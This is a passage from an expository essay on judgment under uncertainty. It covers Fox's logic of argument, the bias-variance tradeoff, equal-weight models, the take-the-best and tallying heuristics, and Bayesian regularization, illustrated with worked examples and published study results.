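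The philosopher Patrick Suppes had addressed such decisions before Fox's paper, in *The Logic of Clinical Judgment* (1979). He thought that possible grave harm to a patient was a particular reason to analyze a decision explicitly. In his example, a patient with a serious heart condition can have bypass surgery, take drugs or go without treatment, and should in theory choose the option with the highest expected utility. But Suppes doubted that doctors could supply all the figures for an individual, or that most patients could use them. He preferred to estimate the chances of recovery, death and serious side effects, along with the cost, from large numbers of patients, and to use the results as a guide. This is sensible for heart surgery, which many people have had, but it can't be done for a new illness because there are no such records.

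### What Fox left open

Fox judged his scheme by whether it was complete, consistent and correct. He admitted that it was incomplete, since the paper covered three terms, his program had about a dozen, and others might turn up. He had found no contradictions so far, but could not rule out that a later addition would produce one. He did not know whether anyone could prove the distinctions correct, but defended them by arguing that they seem obvious, recur throughout the history of probability and are routinely used in science.

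The program fragments in the paper show why consistency needed more attention. Fox's written definition requires a claim to be possible before it can be probable, but the code for "probable" does not check this. If a man has a positive pregnancy test, the code can label pregnancy "probable" because the test is evidence for it, and also "not possible" because a necessary condition is missing. Fox offered the code only as an illustration, and adding the check would remove this contradiction, but a larger program could contain others.

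Fox looked back in *The CREDO stack* on the scheme his group used before they formalized it, and described it as an informal theory whose properties and limitations were unclear. The group responded by developing the logic of argument, which has explicit rules for constructing arguments. Simon Ambler supplied a mathematical account of how supporting arguments combine. The logic does not require the program's knowledge to be consistent. Fox and colleagues thought that contradictions were normal in medicine and science, and wanted programs to manage them.

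This required new definitions. In a version by Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues that Fox described in 2003, a claim is "supported" if there is any argument for it, even one based on contradictory information. It is "plausible" if there is an argument based on consistent information, and "probable" if there is also no consistent argument against it. If a 20-year-old has pain after meals, an ulcer is probable by the 1985 definition as long as no rival diagnosis is stronger, because the pain is evidence for it. By the later definition, an ulcer is only plausible, because the patient's age is an argument against it. The new terms form a clear order from weak support to certainty, but unlike the old ones, they don't separate theoretical arguments from evidence.

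The logic leaves the designer to choose, for each subject, which signs to use, how to combine them and when to stop collecting arguments. The scheme therefore remains incomplete in the sense Fox had conceded, but he regarded this flexibility as a strength and thought decision theory had a more serious gap. The statistician Dennis Lindley had written that the decision maker must first list the available actions, but that "we can provide no scientific advice as to how this should be done". Fox's programs produce their own lists. CAPSULE, for example, finds candidate drugs by applying rules to its database. But the programs' lists omit any drug missing from the database and any disease that no rule connects with the patient's symptoms.

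## Why weaker assumptions can predict better from little data

Fox thought that weak assumptions are safer when nobody knows how a problem behaves. Statistics gives a reason for this in one kind of problem, predicting a given outcome from given cues. When there are few past cases to learn from, a method that estimates less from the data can predict better than one that estimates more.

### Bias, variance and noise

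The expected squared error of a prediction method has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict from the cues. A method that estimates more from the data usually has less bias but more variance, because each estimate also reflects chance features of the sample.

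Suppose a real estate agent wants to predict how far a house's price will be from the local average. A garden puts the price $12,000 above the average, and the lack of one puts it $12,000 below. A garage raises the price by $8,000, and the lack of one lowers it by the same amount. Other factors add random variation with a standard deviation of $20,000, or a variance of 400 when prices are measured in thousands of dollars.

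The agent does not know the two effects. It could give both cues the same weight, 10. Its predictions would then be exactly right for houses with both features or neither, and wrong by 4 for the rest. If all four types of house are equally common, the squared bias averages 8. The variance is zero, because this method uses no data. Alternatively, the agent could fit both weights to past sales. If it has n sales spread evenly over the four types, the fitted weights have no bias and the variance of the predictions is 800/n.

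| Past sales | Error with equal weights | Error with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 + 0 + 400 = 408 | 0 + 40 + 400 = 440 |
| 100 | 8 + 0 + 400 = 408 | 0 + 8 + 400 = 408 |
| 400 | 8 + 0 + 400 = 408 | 0 + 2 + 400 = 402 |

Equal weights are wrong however many sales there are, but with fewer than 100 sales they are less wrong than fitted weights. The example slightly favors equal weights because the agent happened to choose weights of the right average size. Their size would not matter for choosing the more expensive of two houses, since weights of 1 and 1 give the same choice as 10 and 10.

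Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, of degree 4, best predicted new observations. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better there than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true curve.

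### Unit weights

Psychologists had observed this effect in the 1970s. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares three ways of predicting an outcome from several scores: human judgment, a formula with weights fitted by regression, and a formula that puts the scores on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The figures for fitted weights come from cases not used to fit them.

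| Outcome | Data | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 scores | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 scores | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights with 78 patients per predictor, and slightly worse with nine students per predictor. Dawes reported a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. This rule is rough, because equal weights still predicted much better in the third study, where half the sample provided about 18 students per predictor for the fitting.

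This is partly because the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Getting a sign wrong harms predictions far more. Even random weights with the right signs predicted better than the judges in all three studies.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Tallying applies the same idea to a choice between two options. It picks the option that more cues favor. Take-the-best bases each decision on only one cue. It ranks the cues by validity, which is the share of past comparisons a cue got right, counting only those where it favored one option. It then goes down the list to the first cue that distinguishes the two options and ignores the rest. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested take-the-best against more elaborate procedures.

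Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger, using four cues ordered from most to least valid: being a state capital, having a top soccer team, having a university and hosting a trade fair. Neither city is a state capital. City A has a top team but no university or trade fair, while City B has a university and a trade fair but no top team. Take-the-best picks A because the soccer team is the first cue that differs between the cities. Tallying picks B because it has two of the cues and A has one.

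Take-the-best predicted city sizes better than either regression or tallying. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had expected its simplicity to make it slightly less accurate, and decision theorists who heard talks about the work had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also report a larger comparison from 1999 by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein. It covered 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Every method was fitted to one part of the data and tested on another, whereas the older work on unit weights had tested only regression this way. Regression fitted known cases best, but on average both heuristics predicted new cases better, and take-the-best was the most accurate. Take-the-best required looking up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the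 other two methods.

One experiment on why ignoring most of the cues can help changed only how take-the-best ranks them. A "greedy" version recalculates each cue's validity on the comparisons that earlier cues left undecided, so it accounts for overlap between cues. If the first cue settles 60 of 100 comparisons and the second settles 25 more, the greedy version uses only the remaining 15 to estimate the third cue's validity. Ordinary take-the-best uses every comparison that the third cue could settle by itself. On the city data, the greedy version predicted worse than the original, and about as well as much more complex methods.

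This result depends on the environment, though. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments with known rules. Take-the-best beat the greedy version in one and lost in the other, and differences in variance explained both results. Mathematical analysis had shown that take-the-best was free of bias in the environment where it lost, so even a proof that a method makes the right assumptions does not guarantee that it will predict best.

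### Stronger opponents

Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. In *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003), Chater, Oaksford and colleagues therefore tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network, a program that learns decision trees, and two methods that compare a new case with stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when all the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they were trained on more.

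Brighton objected in 2006 that this test had scored the methods on all the cities, including those they had trained on, which favors methods that memorize. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, show similar results for house prices, mammal lifespans and the number of species on the Galápagos islands. Take-the-best beat three standard learning methods at all or most sample sizes.

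The advantage shrank on a larger collection of problems. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 data sets. Trained on half the objects in each, logistic regression chose correctly 74.7% of the time on average, a decision-tree method 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. Even a rule that always used the same single cue reached 73.4%. Şimşek and Buckmann worked at the same institute as Gigerenzer, so the test was not chosen by critics to suit their case.

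Tallying came last in that comparison but was generally the best method when there were only a few training pairs, because it has to learn only which way each cue points. If a cue is right 70% of the time, a person who has seen one informative comparison has a 0.7 probability of getting its direction right, and so a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 probability of deciding a new case correctly. Three comparisons raise this to 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.7. Learning how much weight the cue deserves takes far more data.

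*Simple Regression Models* (2017) compares simple models with state-of-the-art regression on 60 data sets, where the task was to predict quantities instead of choosing between pairs. Simple models such as equal weights routinely did better, especially on small training sets. No simple model did well on every data set, but nearly every data set had at least one that did. This is less helpful for a new problem, because there is little data for finding out which simple model to use.

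### Heuristics as extreme priors

Statisticians have their own way to reduce variance. Ridge regression picks the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

squared errors on the known cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights toward zero, which adds some bias and removes some variance. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to giving each weight a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, and a larger θ means a narrower bell.

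Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, connected tallying with regression by varying the bell-shaped prior on each cue's weight. They assumed that the direction of each cue is known. A higher league position, for instance, makes a soccer team more likely to win if it makes any difference. They therefore cut off the half of each bell on the wrong side of zero, then made the bells narrower. Once the width of the bells, η, is small enough, the average value of every weight is about 0.8η, regardless of the data. These weights are tiny but equal, and a choice between two teams depends only on which has the larger total, so the result is tallying. If the bells are very wide instead, the result is a regression whose weights must have the right signs.

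A second model produces take-the-best. Its prior suppresses what the data show about overlap between cues, but not what they show about how well each cue predicts on its own. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, following the strongest single cue produces exactly the same choices as take-the-best, and counting the cues produces the same choices as tallying.

Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on the 20 data sets from 1999. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on each, at every training sample size. The regression end of the scale also beat tallying once both had the right signs for the cues, so much of tallying's earlier success came from regression getting those signs wrong. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

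In the real estate agent's problem, a compromise between equal and fitted weights predicts better than either. With 100 past sales, both have an error of 408. If the agent moves each fitted weight halfway toward 10, the squared bias and the variance are each 2, a quarter of 8, and the error is 404. With 20 sales, the best policy is to move five-sixths of the way, for an error of about 407, and with 400 sales, one-fifth of the way, for 401.6. But these fractions depend on the noise and on how unequal the true effects are, which the agent does not know. Similarly, the best strength for the 20 data sets could be identified only from performance on the test cases, so those results show that a better prior existed but not that someone with a handful of cases could have picked it.

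Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, made this choice less critical. They replaced the penalty's target of zero with a heuristic's solution, so a stronger prior pulls the weights toward tallying or take-the-best. Take-the-best can supply a target because it makes the same choices as a weighted sum in which each weight is double the next, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. With 50 training pairs from each of the same 20 data sets, these models predicted well at every strength of the prior, while ridge regression got worse when its prior was too strong. A target made by shuffling the regression weights did not work, so the heuristic captured something true about these problems.

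Other derivations support the same conclusion. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, wrote take-the-best as a probabilistic model, which lets users add prior information or include the heuristic in a larger model. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives take-the-best for a reasoner who is unsure how reliable the cues are, and for whom the best procedure is to take the cues in order of validity and stop early. Under a certain condition on the cues, this procedure matched take-the-best in all 26,696 simulated comparisons. When all cues are equally valid, it becomes tallying. The simulations checked the proof and did not measure how well either method predicts.

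### A weak method with a strong prior

These results make it harder to call tallying weak. It is weak in Newell's sense because it needs very little information. But it looks much stronger in Fox's sense, because it acts like a fixed belief that all cues matter equally, which no amount of data can change. Henrion had made a similar complaint about programs that count reports.

Still, a person can tally without holding any such belief. Before any data arrive, even a moderate prior that treats all the cues alike gives them equal weights on average, so a Bayesian who knows only the cues' directions would make the same choices as the tallier. The two methods differ once data arrive, because only the Bayesian adjusts the weights.

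Gigerenzer and Brighton claimed that more information or computation can make predictions worse even when it takes no extra time or effort. Parpart and colleagues argue that discarding information is never the best solution, because a person can always keep it and give it less influence. Both groups are right about the methods they compared. Heuristics did beat methods that relied too heavily on small samples, and a Bayesian with the correct prior would do at least as well as either. But the Bayesian is guaranteed to do so only if the model is correctly specified, as in the small worlds Savage had in mind. Someone with an unfamiliar problem may be unable to tell whether the prior is correct, and can then reasonably start by tallying and move to fitted weights as cases accumulate.

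### Known cues and known outcomes

In nearly all these tests, somebody had already chosen the cues and recorded the outcome, such as a city's population or a house's price. Only the numbers linking cues to outcomes were missing. A better way of weighting the evidence for causes A and B does not help the doctor who has never thought of cause C.

Dawes thought the real contribution of experts was choosing the cues, which no formula could do for them. In a study he cites, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

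Dawes applied equal weights even where the goal could not be defined precisely. A university might want to admit the students who will eventually have the most fulfilling careers. Nobody can say exactly what makes a career fulfilling, or measure it for twenty years, so the university can't fit weights to data. It can still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation if it believes that higher values of each go with more fulfilling careers. This gives it a consistent policy but no way to find out whether the policy works.

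In 1974, people in Denver were arguing for or against particular bullets for the city's police. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, then asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those points. The policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. They could not agree on how important each aim was, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three. The city council accepted it. According to Dawes, only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other, and any set of weights would have selected one of those eight.
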